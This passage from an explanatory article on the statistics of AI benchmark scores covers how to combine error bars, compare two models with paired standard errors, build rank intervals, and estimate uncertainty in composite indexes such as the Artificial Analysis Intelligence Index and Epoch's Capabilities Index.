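| Subdivision, 100 combinations | [0.636, 0.757] | 1.20 |
| Subdivision, 10,000 combinations | [0.645, 0.748] | 1.02 |
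| Affine arithmetic on the original formula | [0.634, 0.762] | 1.26 |

Halving the error bars on precision and recall would reduce the affine figure to about 1.13, while the interval from the direct calculation would still be about three times too wide. Affine arithmetic needs more storage and computing at each step, but this hardly matters for a handful of benchmark scores. The main effort is in identifying the sources of error, which is worthwhile in long calculations that reuse earlier results and when several scores share a known source of error. For a short formula like F1, it is enough to rewrite the formula or evaluate it at the end points.

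A reader can combine several methods by taking the overlap of their ranges. If each range is guaranteed to contain the true range, the overlap contains it too, as Gray and colleagues note.

### What the result guarantees

The range for F1 is certain to contain the true value only if the ranges for precision and recall contain theirs. If those are 95% confidence intervals, each misses its true value 5% of the time, and the F1 range may be wrong whenever either does.

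NIST's *Bonferroni's method* explains the Bonferroni inequality: the probability that several intervals all contain their true values is at least one minus the sum of their probabilities of missing. With k inputs at 95%, the coverage of the result is therefore at least 1 − 0.05k. This lower bound is 90% for F1, which has two inputs, 55% for a formula with nine inputs, and zero for one with twenty. Inputs with guaranteed ranges do not count towards k.

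Coverage can fall as low as 55%. Suppose each of nine scores is exactly right unless its grader breaks, which happens 5% of the time and lowers the score by 40 points. The score ± 3 then has 95% coverage. But one broken grader lowers the average by 4.4 points, so the average ± 3 misses the true average whenever any grader breaks. This happens 37% of the time if the graders break independently. If no two ever break at once, it happens 45% of the time, which leaves 55% coverage.

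To guarantee 95% coverage for any formula, each of the k inputs needs an interval with coverage of 1 − 0.05/k. For nine inputs that is 99.44%, which widens a 95% interval of ± 3 to about ± 4.2 if each error is normal. *Bond strength uncertainty quantification via confidence intervals for nondestructive evaluation* (2025) combines two confidence statements about glued materials by multiplying their coverages instead of adding the chances of a miss. Doing the same for nine independent inputs would lower the required coverage only to 99.43%.

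Weighted sums, which include averages and differences, have a much better guarantee if the estimates are unbiased and jointly normal. Jointly normal means that every weighted sum of the errors is itself normal. Let σᵢ be the standard error of score i, wᵢ its weight, and ρᵢⱼ the correlation between the errors of scores i and j, with ρᵢᵢ = 1. Then

Var(Σ wᵢXᵢ) = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ ≤ Σᵢ Σⱼ |wᵢ||wⱼ|σᵢσⱼ = (Σ |wᵢ|σᵢ)².

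The inequality holds because correlations lie between −1 and 1, so the standard error of the sum is at most Σ|wᵢ|σᵢ. Interval arithmetic gives the sum a half-width of 1.96 times that bound, so the interval extends at least 1.96 standard errors to either side. Its coverage is at least 95%, however many scores there are and however their errors are correlated.

The coverage is exactly 95% when all the weighted errors move together perfectly. For these sums, interval arithmetic gives the same answer as the correlation formula does when it uses the worst possible correlations.

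The interval for a sum can miss more than 5% of the time even when each error is normal on its own. Suppose two normal errors, each with a standard error of 1, are always among their largest 5% together but in reverse order, so that the largest value of one goes with the smallest value of the other's top 5%. The sum then exceeds 3.92, or twice 1.96, in all of these cases. If the lowest 5% are paired the same way, the interval for the sum misses 10% of the time, the most the Bonferroni inequality allows. Actuarial Review's *In Praise of Value at Risk* calls this reversed pairing, which insurers study because it can make a combined loss exceed the sum of the separate limits, "a circus trick". It describes very skewed errors and errors with frequent extreme values as more dangerous in practice. The broken graders produce skewed errors.

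In *An Academic Response to Basel 3.5*, Embrechts, Puccetti and colleagues (2014) report that the better guarantee holds for "elliptical" distributions, which include the joint normal. They warn that financial losses may not follow such a distribution, particularly in a crisis. Benchmark scores are usually close to jointly normal when the tests are large and have many independent questions, but may not be when the tests are small or have a few large groups of questions.

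For F1 and other nonlinear formulas, the 95% guarantee holds only approximately, and only when the errors are small enough that the formula is nearly linear across the ranges. Without that condition, the guarantee for F1 is 90%. None of these guarantees holds when the scores have a large bias, such as when a flawed answer key raises every score.

### What the guarantee costs

If each score has an error of ± 3, interval arithmetic gives their average an error of ± 3, whether there are nine scores or a hundred. If the errors are independent, the root-sum-of-squares rule gives ± 1 for nine scores and ± 0.3 for a hundred.

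If nine scores each have a 95% interval of ± 3, interval arithmetic also gives their average an interval of ± 3. When the errors are normal and independent, that interval misses the true average only about four times in a billion. An evaluator who knows that the errors are independent gains almost nothing from it, since it is three times as wide as the ± 1 needed for 95% coverage. The excess width is smaller when the errors are correlated. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the correct 95% interval is ± 2.2.

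Assuming independence without evidence can be a much worse mistake. Gray and colleagues consider five quantities, each known only to lie between 0 and 1, and ask how likely their sum is to reach 4.5. In a simulation that assumes they are independent and that all values are equally likely, the probability is about 1 in 4,000. If all five have the same value, the probability is 1 in 10. Interval arithmetic gives only the range [0, 5], which is all the stated facts support.

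The difference is smaller with only two inputs. Henrion (2021), in *bootComb*, estimates how common signs of hepatitis D infection are by multiplying two rates:

- the share of people who carry hepatitis B, 3.5%, with a 95% interval from 2.7% to 5.0%;
- the share of those carriers who have hepatitis D antibodies, 4.5%, with a 95% interval from 3.6% to 5.7%.

Interval arithmetic gives a range of 0.09% to 0.29% for the product. Henrion's software fits a distribution to each interval, draws many pairs of values independently, and takes the middle 95% of their products, which runs from 0.11% to 0.25%. In simulations, 95.1% of intervals computed this way contained the true value.

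*Relaxation of the parameter independence assumption in the bootComb R package* (2022) repeated the calculation with positively correlated inputs and got 0.10% to 0.26%, so the interval that assumed independence would have been slightly too narrow. Henrion had expected the method to give overly wide intervals if the inputs were not independent.

Whether the worst case is plausible depends on the formula. For an average, the worst case is when all the errors are in the same direction, which a shared grader could cause. For a difference between two scores, it is when the errors are in opposite directions. This is unlikely when two models answer the same questions, because an unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores, so their errors are usually in the same direction. The ± 7 in 10 ± 7 therefore allows for an unlikely combination of errors.

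## Subtracting scores to compare two models

Suppose model A scores 72 ± 3 percent and model B scores 68 ± 3 percent on the same benchmark, where both errors are 95% half-widths. Interval arithmetic gives a difference of 4 ± 6, so the models could be equally good. The root-sum-of-squares rule gives 4 ± 4.2, which still includes zero. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the difference is 4 ± 3, and A is better at the 95% level. The conclusion depends on the correlation, which a reader can't work out from the two error bars.

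### Subtracting question by question

When both models answer the same questions, the luck of the draw affects both scores and partly cancels in the difference. To measure how much of it cancels, let aᵢ and bᵢ be the models' scores on question i, and let dᵢ = aᵢ − bᵢ. The average of the dᵢ is the difference between the benchmark scores. For n independent questions its standard error is √(Var(d)/n). Expanding Var(d) with the general formula for a weighted sum, with weights 1 and −1, gives the paired standard error:

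SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B).

Here r is the correlation between the two models' scores across the questions. It replaces the error correlation ρ, and anyone with the question-level results can calculate r.

If each answer is either right or wrong, the difference between the models' scores depends only on the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. A score near 70% with a half-width of 3 points implies a test of about 900 questions, of which A gets 648 right and B gets 612.

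| | r = 0 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only A is right | 207 | 113 |
| Only B is right | 171 | 77 |
| A's lead, in questions | 36 | 36 |
| 95% half-width, in questions | 38 | 27 |

The half-width is about 1.96 times the square root of the number of disagreements. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows that the bootstrap and the sign test, which treats each disagreement as a coin toss, lead to the same rule.

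For questions that come in groups, Miller applies the clustered formula to the differences. The evaluator adds up dᵢ − d̄ within each group, squares each group's total, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by n.

Miller asks developers to publish the score difference, its paired standard error and the correlation for each pair of models. This table shows the suggested format with data for two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, and HumanEval contains 164 Python programming problems.

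| Benchmark (fictional data) | Galleon minus Dreadnought | Paired standard error | 95% interval | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | +2.5 | 0.7 | +1.2 to +3.8 | 0.50 |
| HumanEval | −3.1 | 2.1 | −7.2 to +1.0 | 0.64 |
| MGSM | −2.7 | 1.7 | −6.1 to +0.7 | 0.37 |

Dreadnought leads on two of the three benchmarks, but only Galleon's lead on MATH is clearly more than noise. The HumanEval row is not quite consistent. Miller gives the two scores standard errors of 3.2 and 3.0, which combine to 2.6 at a correlation of 0.64. Using 2.6 as the standard error of the difference doesn't change the conclusion that Dreadnought's lead on HumanEval could be noise.

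### Correlations in real results

Wang, a researcher at Meta, measured the paired standard error for more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks. On most benchmarks, when two models had similar accuracy, the standard error of the difference between their scores was about the same as that of a single score. Two equally accurate models have equal standard errors, so the paired formula becomes SE × √(2(1 − r)), which equals SE when r = 0.5.

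Wang explains the pattern with a simple statistical model, in which both models have the same probability u of answering a given question correctly. Across questions, u follows a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, where p is the models' accuracy, so most questions are either very easy or very hard for them. The variance of u is p(1 − p)/2, exactly half the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer. This half comes from the questions' difficulty, which the models share. The other half comes from randomness in their answers, which is independent between the models, so r is 0.5.

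It follows that r should be higher if each score averages several answers per question, because averaging shrinks the independent half. In Wang's model, five answers per question would raise r to 0.83. Wang gives typical figures for two models that each get about half of HumanEval right:

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest lead that excludes zero |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 points | 11 points |
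| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Averaging repeated answers also lets a paired comparison detect smaller differences, which helps in planning a test. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, having each model answer every question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest difference that the comparison would detect 80% of the time from about 13 points to about 7.5.

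The value of 0.5 has exceptions. On multiple-choice tests where models do little better than guessing, Wang found errors closer to those of independent answers. Two entries on SWE-bench Verified were also an exception, because they differed only by a fixed filter and the model did not answer again. Wang did not adjust for grouped questions, and all the benchmarks in the study graded correctness.

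Other evidence also suggests that the same questions are hard for different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used multiple-choice answers from two leaderboards, with 349 and 71 models, to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Agreement was substantial, and higher among more accurate models. This measure can't replace r in the paired formula, because r doesn't depend on which wrong answer a model chose.

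### When only the two scores are published

The best remedy is to get the question-level results, which Wang notes many leading benchmarks release, including SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. Without them, a reader can calculate the error bar on the difference for a plausible range of correlations between the two scores. For 72 ± 3 and 68 ± 3, the difference is 4, and correlations from 0.3 to 0.7 give half-widths from 3.5 down to 2.3, so the interval excludes zero across that range.

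A reader can also report the correlation at which the verdict changes. If the half-widths are h_A and h_B and the lead is D, it is

r* = (h_A² + h_B² − D²)/(2 × h_A × h_B).

Here r* is 0.11. The correlation is usually much higher, so A is probably better. If A led by only 2 points, r* would be 0.78, and the published numbers would not be enough to tell whether A is better.

For right-or-wrong questions, the scores limit r. Models that score 72% and 68% must both be right on at least 40% of the questions, and can both be right on at most 68%. r is therefore between −0.43 and 0.91, which gives a half-width between 5.1 and 1.3. Interval arithmetic's ±6 would require r to be −1, which is impossible with these scores.

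The root-sum-of-squares rule, which assumes no correlation, is the right one when the models answered separately drawn sets of questions. It is also right when the error bars cover only run-to-run variation, because each model's random choices are independent of the other's. The result then applies only to the questions in the test.

### Why overlapping intervals are not a tie

Many readers would call the ranges 69–75 and 65–71 a tie because they overlap. Two ranges overlap exactly when interval arithmetic gives a difference that includes zero, so these readers are applying the strictest of the three rules. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for authors and reviewers, lists this misreading among common errors in those fields.

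Wright, Klein and Wieczorek (2019), in *A Primer on Visualizations for Comparing Populations*, prove that if two 95% intervals do not overlap, the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero, whatever the correlation. This is because the standard error of a difference is never more than SE_A + SE_B. But two intervals can overlap even when the interval for the difference excludes zero. In their example, the average journey to work takes 24.51 minutes in Colorado and 24.11 in Michigan. The 90% intervals for the two averages overlap, but the 90% interval for the difference runs from 0.05 to 0.75 minutes.

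If two models are equally good and their scores have equal standard errors and independent errors, their 95% intervals will fail to overlap only 0.6% of the time. A reader who calls the models different only when the intervals don't overlap is therefore testing at the 0.6% level instead of the 5% level. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figure falls to about 0.01%.

Goldstein and Healy (1995), in *The Graphical Presentation of a Collection of Means*, proposed drawing narrower intervals for such comparisons. To make a gap correspond to a 5% test, each interval should extend z standard errors to either side, where

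z × (SE_A + SE_B) = 1.96 × √(SE_A² + SE_B²).

With equal standard errors, z is 1.96/√2 = 1.386, which gives an 83.4% interval. *Contrasting Diversity Values* likewise found in simulations that 84% intervals best matched a 5% test in almost every scenario.

The 83.4% level is right when the errors are normal and independent and the two standard errors are equal. If one standard error is much larger than the other, the right level approaches 95%. For more than two estimates, Goldstein and Healy choose a single z that makes the error rate average 5% over all pairs, so the rate for any one pair can be higher or lower.

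The independence assumption fails when the models answer the same questions. With equal standard errors and correlation r, z becomes 1.386 × √(1 − r), which is 0.98 at r = 0.5. Bars of one standard error are therefore about right for comparing two such models by eye, though they are easy to misread as a guide to a single score. In the example, the bars run from 70.5 to 73.5 and from 66.5 to 69.5, with a clear gap between them.

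Wang points out that no single error bar per model can be right for every comparison. Two versions of the same model may give very similar answers, while a rival's answers are very different. The difference between the two versions' scores then has a much smaller error than the difference between either score and the rival's.

### Comparing many models

Fifteen models form 105 pairs. If all 15 were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about five false differences on average. By the Bonferroni inequality, testing each of k comparisons at the 0.05/k level keeps the chance of at least one false difference at or below 5%.

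The number of tests, k, depends on which comparisons the reader wants to make. Comparing one model with the other 14 takes 14 tests, and comparing every pair takes 105. At a correlation of 0.5, A's lead over B has a p-value of 0.009, meaning that equally good models would show a gap at least this large 0.9% of the time. That is convincing if A against B was the only comparison planned, but if it was one of 14, the p-value is above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0036.

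Holm's correction gives the same protection and detects more differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1) and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. With p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, only the first passes Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0167. Holm's thresholds are 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three pass. The correction works however the tests are correlated, and comparisons with the same model are correlated because they share that model's errors.

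### Intervals for ranks

In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) use these tests to put a confidence interval around each model's leaderboard rank. They run a paired test for every pair of models, in both directions, and apply Holm's correction. If 3 of 15 models are significantly better than a given model and 7 are significantly worse, its confidence interval runs from rank 4 to rank 8.

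Their main intervals have marginal coverage, which means each one contains its model's true rank at least 95% of the time. Someone who picks a model after seeing the ranking needs simultaneous coverage, a 95% chance that all the intervals are right at once. Simultaneous coverage requires applying Holm's correction to all the tests together, which makes the intervals wider.

Neuhof and Benjamini tried the method on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. They had results for 15 models under 100 different wordings of the prompt, and sampled 100 questions per subject. The difference between two models' average scores was the same in every benchmark-wide analysis, but its error depended on what they counted as an independent unit:

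| Unit | Number of units | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 570,000 | Every model has a definite rank |
| Prompt wording | 100 | Nearly the same |
| Subject | 57 | Intervals overlap; three models could be fourth |

The first analysis treats answers to the same question as independent, so its intervals aren't reliable for new questions. The prompt analysis covers new wordings of the same questions. Only the subject analysis covers new subjects, and it assumes that MMLU's 57 subjects are like a random sample of those a user might care about. Its intervals are wider, but the smaller number of units doesn't explain this, because a random 57 of the 100 prompts gave results consistent with the full set.

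The average also hides subjects that don't separate the models. In virology nearly all the models were statistically equivalent, while in clinical knowledge they formed several distinct groups. Neuhof and Benjamini classed 27 of the 57 subjects as uninformative because at least 14 of the 15 models could have been in the top three.

Even if an evaluator is sure that two models differ, the difference may be too small to matter. When Neuhof and Benjamini counted only differences of more than 2 percentage points, rank intervals overlapped in all three analyses. In an extreme example from Wang, one model has a 60% chance of getting each true-or-false question right and another has a 61% chance. With enough answers per question, an evaluator could be sure that the second model is better, but a majority vote over many answers would bring both models' scores close to 100%.

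In a companion paper, *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), Neuhof and Benjamini simulated leaderboards to check whether a bootstrap could replace the tests. Bootstrap intervals covered the true ranks 98% of the time when no models were tied, but only 66% when some were. Their own method reached 98% with ties. They count a tied model as covered only if its interval includes every rank it shares. The bootstrap tends to miss this strict standard because each resample breaks the tie by chance.

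They also compared their corrected rank intervals with those of Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers. Since November 2025, Arena has shown a "rank spread", the best and worst ranks a model could hold, given all the models' confidence intervals. Of 45 models, the corrected intervals matched Arena's spread for 23, were wider for 21 and were narrower for one. Arena computes its spread by checking which confidence intervals overlap. This check is stricter than necessary for comparing a single pair, which partly makes up for the lack of a correction for multiple comparisons.

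## Averaging several benchmarks into one index

An index combines a model's scores on several benchmarks into one number, usually a weighted average. We can calculate the error of that average with the formula for a weighted sum if we know the error of each score and how correlated the errors are. A publisher may report neither, but the weights and the number of questions in each benchmark are often public, which is enough for a rough calculation.

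Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes both for its Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1, from November 2026, averages nine benchmarks in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general).

### The error of the Intelligence Index

If each component score is the percentage of questions answered correctly, is near 50%, and has error only from the choice of questions, then a test of n independent questions has a 95% half-width of 98/√n percentage points. Multiplying this half-width by the test's weight gives its contribution to the error of the index.

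| Component | Weight | Questions | 95% half-width | Contribution, in index points | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 15% | 70 | ±11.7 | 1.76 | 27% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | 10% | 40 | ±15.5 | 1.55 | 21% |
| AA-Briefcase (office projects) | 15% | 91 | ±10.3 | 1.54 | 21% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real software) | 15% | 132 | ±8.5 | 1.28 | 14% |
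| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 10% | 66 | ±12.1 | 1.21 | 13% |
| GDP.pdf (long documents) | 5% | 100 | ±9.8 | 0.49 | 2% |
| HLE-Diamond (academic questions) | 10% | 1,000 | ±3.1 | 0.31 | 0.8% |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 5% | 657 | ±3.8 | 0.19 | 0.3% |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy (facts) | 10% | 3,000 | ±1.8 | 0.18 | 0.3% |
| AA-Omniscience, avoiding false answers | 5% | 3,000 | ±1.8 | 0.09 | 0.1% |

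Interval arithmetic adds the contributions, which gives ±8.6 points, while the root-sum-of-squares rule gives ±3.4. The two AA-Omniscience components use the same questions, so their errors aren't independent, but these errors are so small that even a perfect correlation would leave the root-sum-of-squares total at ±3.4.

For errors from the choice of questions, ±3.4 is the better figure, because each benchmark has its own questions and an unusually easy set on one doesn't make an easy set on another more likely. If the errors are independent, the chance that the index is off by more than 8.6 points is less than one in a million. Interval arithmetic would also make the index nearly useless for comparisons, because the difference between two models would have an error of ±17.2. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5.0 in October, the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58 and the best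 open-weights model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, a gap that interval arithmetic would count as a possible tie.

Five tests with a total of 399 tasks account for 96% of the variance, although the index has 5,156 questions in all. The general category has a quarter of the weight but contributes only 1% of the variance. Doubling the five tests would take 399 new tasks and reduce the error to ±2.4, whereas doubling AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond would take 4,000 new questions and leave it at ±3.4.

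### How far the simplifications matter

AA-Briefcase scores models with an Elo rating, like those of chess players, rather than a share of right answers. AI judges compare two models' work on the same task, and Artificial Analysis combines the results with pass rates on a checklist to calculate the rating. It then converts the rating to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula (Elo − 500)/2000. The ±10.3 in the table is only a placeholder, equivalent to about ±205 Elo points. If AA-Briefcase had no error, the index would still have an error of ±3.0, or ±7.1 by interval arithmetic.

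The placeholder could also be too small, because the 91 tasks belong to only four business scenarios. If two tasks from the same scenario had a correlation of just 0.1, Qiu's correction for grouped questions would multiply AA-Briefcase's error by about 1.8 and widen the index's error to ±4.1.

Scores far from 50% have smaller errors. Raschka's (2026) gallery of language model designs lists Mistral Large 4 at 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general, with a total of 26.0. If each component's score is close to its category's score, the total has an error of ±2.7.

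Repeated answers also reduce the error. Models attempt each task three times in FrontierCode and the two Terminal-Bench tests, and five times in CritPt and GDP.pdf. If half the variance of a single answer is randomness, as in Wang's model, the repeats reduce the error from ±3.4 to ±2.9.

### The interval that the publisher states

The methodology for version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index gives no confidence interval for the index. For version 4.0, released in January 2026, Artificial Analysis estimated a 95% confidence interval of less than ±1%, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. It based the estimate on experiments that ran certain models on the tests more than ten times, so the interval covers only run-to-run variation.

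It may not fit the current version either. Under Wang's assumption, run-to-run variation alone is about ±1.6 in version 5.0.1, and the placeholder for AA-Briefcase contributes almost half of that variance.

The choice of interval affects how we read the rankings. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts Gemini 4 Carbon at 60, Claude Opus 5.5 at 59 and GPT-6.2 Sol at 57. With ±1 on each score, the difference between two models has an error of ±1.4, so Gemini's 3-point lead over Sol is clear on these questions. For other questions of the same kind, the error is about ±3.4 if the two models' results have the typical correlation of 0.5, and somewhat less because of the repeats. Gemini's lead over Sol is then about as large as the error, and its 1-point lead over Claude is well within it. The article also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra gained 5 points over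 GPT-6 Astra, which is more than the error.

### Errors that several benchmarks share

Errors from other sources may not be independent, because several benchmarks use the same tools:

- GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, grades the answers in GDP.pdf, AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, which make up 30% of the index.
- Stirrup, a program that lets a model work as an agent, runs AA-Briefcase, FrontierCode and CritPt, which make up 40%.
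- A similar program, mini-swe-agent, runs both Terminal-Bench tests, which make up 25%.

Settings such as the amount of reasoning a model may do can affect all nine benchmarks.

If a shared cause shifts every score in a group by δ points, it shifts the index by Wδ, where W is the group's total weight. Suppose a model works badly with Stirrup and loses 5 points on each of the three tests, which lowers its index score by 2 points. An evaluator who treated these as three independent errors of 5 points would allow for an index error of only 1.2 points. If ±5 is the 95% half-width for the effect of Stirrup, combining it with the error from the choice of questions widens the index's interval from ±3.4 to ±3.9. Using more questions would not reduce the error due to Stirrup.

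A change of judge in August suggests how large such effects are. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced three different graders with GPT-5.6 Luna on AA-Omniscience, AA-LCR (a test of reasoning over long documents) and Humanity's Last Exam, the predecessor of HLE-Diamond. Most models' index scores moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. The company updated a customer-service benchmark in the same release, so the judge may not explain the whole gain. The changes differed from model to model, so they would not cancel in a comparison of two models.

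### Correlated scores are not correlated errors

Epoch AI measured how similarly different benchmarks rank the same models. Across 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation was 0.73. It was 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 for benchmarks from the same category. (A methods note on the same page gives the last two figures the other way round.)

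It is tempting to use these figures as ρ in the formula for the error of an average, but they measure something else. Let Xₘᵦ be the score of model m on benchmark b, and write it as Tₘᵦ + eₘᵦ, where T is the true score and e is the error. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the covariance of two benchmarks across models is

Cov(X₁, X₂) = Cov(T₁, T₂) + Cov(e₁, e₂).

The first term is large because models that are good at mathematics tend to be good at coding. It would still be large if the benchmarks had no error. The error of one model's index depends only on how e₁ and e₂ would vary together if we tested the same model again with new questions. When the benchmarks have separate questions and no shared tools, the covariance of e₁ and e₂ is zero, even if the benchmarks rank models similarly.

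Score correlations also depend on which models are in the data. Epoch AI points out that one benchmark has results for models ranging from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any two benchmarks would rank such different models in the same order. Removing the old models would lower the correlation without changing the error of any remaining score.

With ρ = 0.73 between every pair of components, this mistake would make the error of the Intelligence Index appear to be ±7.5 instead of ±3.4.

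### The bootstrap and the hierarchical model

If question-level results are available, an evaluator can calculate the error of an average without assuming that all scores are near 50%. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) compares two ways to do this.

The first is the bootstrap, which here resamples each benchmark's questions separately and then recalculates the average across benchmarks. It therefore treats the benchmarks' errors as independent.

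The second is a Bayesian hierarchical model. The number of correct answers by model i on benchmark j follows a binomial distribution with success rate θᵢⱼ. The success rates of one model come from a shared distribution, Beta(αᵢ, βᵢ). Both αᵢ and βᵢ have priors, or starting assumptions about their values. The shared distribution pulls the estimates from small benchmarks towards the model's typical success rate, which makes them less variable. An extended version could include correlations between benchmarks. But evaluators have to choose the priors, and the calculation is harder.

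The bootstrap and the hierarchical model nearly agree when there is plenty of data. Longjohn and colleagues applied both to VTAB, a set of 19 image-recognition tasks with 711 to 73,728 test images each. They had only the published accuracies, so they simulated answers that matched them. The leading model averaged 68.0% by both methods, with an 83.4% interval of 67.8% to 68.1% by the bootstrap and 67.7% to 68.2% by the hierarchical model.

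The bootstrap and Bayesian methods give different results in a simulated example with three tasks of 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. Model A has a true success rate of 50% on every task. Model B has 52.5% on the first and 50% on the others, so its average is 0.83 points higher. In the simulated results, B gets 115 of the first task's 200 questions right and A gets 100, and both get exactly half of the rest. The bootstrap interval for B's lead runs from −1.0 to 5.9 points. The Bayesian interval runs from 0.3 to 2.1, and Longjohn and colleagues count this as a success because the interval is entirely above zero and B is in fact the better model.

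But their priors already favored B. They centered A's shared distribution on Beta(2000, 2000), with an average of 50%, and B's on Beta(2100, 1900), with an average of 52.5%. This is like having already seen each model give 4,000 answers on every task, with B doing better on all three. On the first task, the assumed answers outnumber the real ones by 20 to 1.

We can test how much the prior contributed by repeating the calculation with other priors. The last three rows of this table use a normal approximation, which also reproduces the published Bayesian interval.

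| Method | 95% interval for B's lead, in points |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap | −1.0 to 5.9 |
| Bayesian, prior favors B | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| Prior that favors B, with no data | 1.1 to 3.9 |
| Bayesian, equally strong prior that favors neither | −0.8 to 1.0 |
| Bayesian, equally strong prior that favors A | −1.9 to −0.1 |

The prior excludes zero before the models have answered any questions. With a neutral prior of the same strength, the interval includes zero. If the prior favors A, the same data appear to show that A is better, even though B got more answers right. The example therefore doesn't show that hierarchical models detect differences that the bootstrap misses.

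The bootstrap interval isn't wrong either. It contains the true lead of 0.83 points, and although it also includes zero, that doesn't mean the models are equal. The first task has only 200 questions, and it would need about 5,700 for the interval to be narrow enough to separate a lead of 0.83 points from zero.

A prior can be useful if it comes from evidence, such as earlier results on similar tasks. An evaluator who uses such a prior should also report the result under a prior that treats the models alike.

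### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index, the ECI, also uses a Bayesian model, but applies the same priors to every AI model. It can compare models tested on different benchmarks. An early version described by Epoch AI combined scores from about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains the current calculation.

1. **Predict each score.** Every model m has a capability Cₘ, and every benchmark b has a difficulty Dᵦ and a slope αᵦ. The expected score is μ = 1/(1 + exp(−αᵦ(Cₘ − Dᵦ))). It is 50% when capability equals difficulty, and it rises faster on benchmarks with a steeper slope. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Between capabilities of 140 and 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.
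2. **Allow for noise.** Actual scores follow a beta distribution around μ, which keeps them between 0 and 1. Their standard deviation is 2σᵦ√(μ(1 − μ)), so it equals σᵦ when the expected score is 50% and shrinks towards either end.
3. **Fit everything together.** The priors for capability and difficulty are wide and flat. A sampling program produces thousands of draws, each of which is a complete set of plausible capabilities, difficulties, slopes and noise levels. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included.
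4. **Set the scale.** In every draw, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the capabilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at exactly 130 and GPT-5 is at exactly 150.
5. **Report the result.** A model's ECI is the average of its values over all draws. Its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

The program estimates σᵦ from how far scores lie from the fitted curves and does not use the error bars of the individual benchmarks. σᵦ therefore includes sampling error, differences in test settings and the particular strengths of each model. Poor settings on one benchmark add to this noise, but if the same settings lower all of a model's scores, the model looks less capable.

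Epoch AI doesn't choose weights either, because the fit determines them. If difficulty and slope are known, benchmark b adds about αᵦ²μ(1 − μ)/(4σᵦ²) to the precision of a model's estimated capability, where precision is 1 divided by the variance. A benchmark therefore counts most if it has a steep slope, little noise and a score near 50%, and it hardly counts if the model scores close to 0 or 100%. With equal noise, ARC-AGI would count about seven times as much as WeirdML for a model with a capability near 145.

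### Comparing models that share anchors

The fixed values for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no uncertainty by construction. This doesn't mean that their capabilities are known exactly. In each draw, the reported value is

ECIₘ = 130 + 20 × (Cₘ − C_Sonnet)/(C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet),

so any error in the two anchors moves into the intervals of all the other models. For a model at 166, a small error in the ECI is approximately

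eₘ − 1.8 × e_GPT-5 + 0.8 × e_Sonnet,

where each e is an error in capability, measured in ECI points. Because 166 is far above both anchors, GPT-5's error counts almost twice as much as the model's own.

A model's own interval is enough to compare it with GPT-5, because it already describes the model's distance from 150. Two other models are harder to compare. Suppose their values are 166 and 164, and the capabilities of both models and both anchors have independent standard errors of 1 point. The models' 90% intervals are then ±3.6 and ±3.4, but the interval for their difference is only ±2.3, because the anchors' errors shift both models almost equally and nearly cancel. The root-sum-of-squares rule would give ±5.0, because it assumes that the two models' errors are independent. Errors in the difficulties and slopes of the benchmarks can cancel in the same way.

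The correct way to compare two models is to subtract one's value from the other's in every draw and take the percentiles of the differences. Epoch AI's published data table gives the ends of each model's interval, but these don't show how strongly two models' errors are correlated.

Elo ratings with a fixed reference model have the same property. Artificial Analysis sets GPT-5.5 at exactly 1000 on AA-Briefcase.

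### The choice of weights and scales

All the intervals so far assume that the weights are right. But a weight expresses how much someone cares about a kind of task, which testing can't measure. It would be strange to choose weights for precision alone. If Artificial Analysis pooled all 5,156 questions and counted each equally, the error of its index would fall from ±3.4 to ±1.4, but AA-Omniscience would make up 58% of the index.

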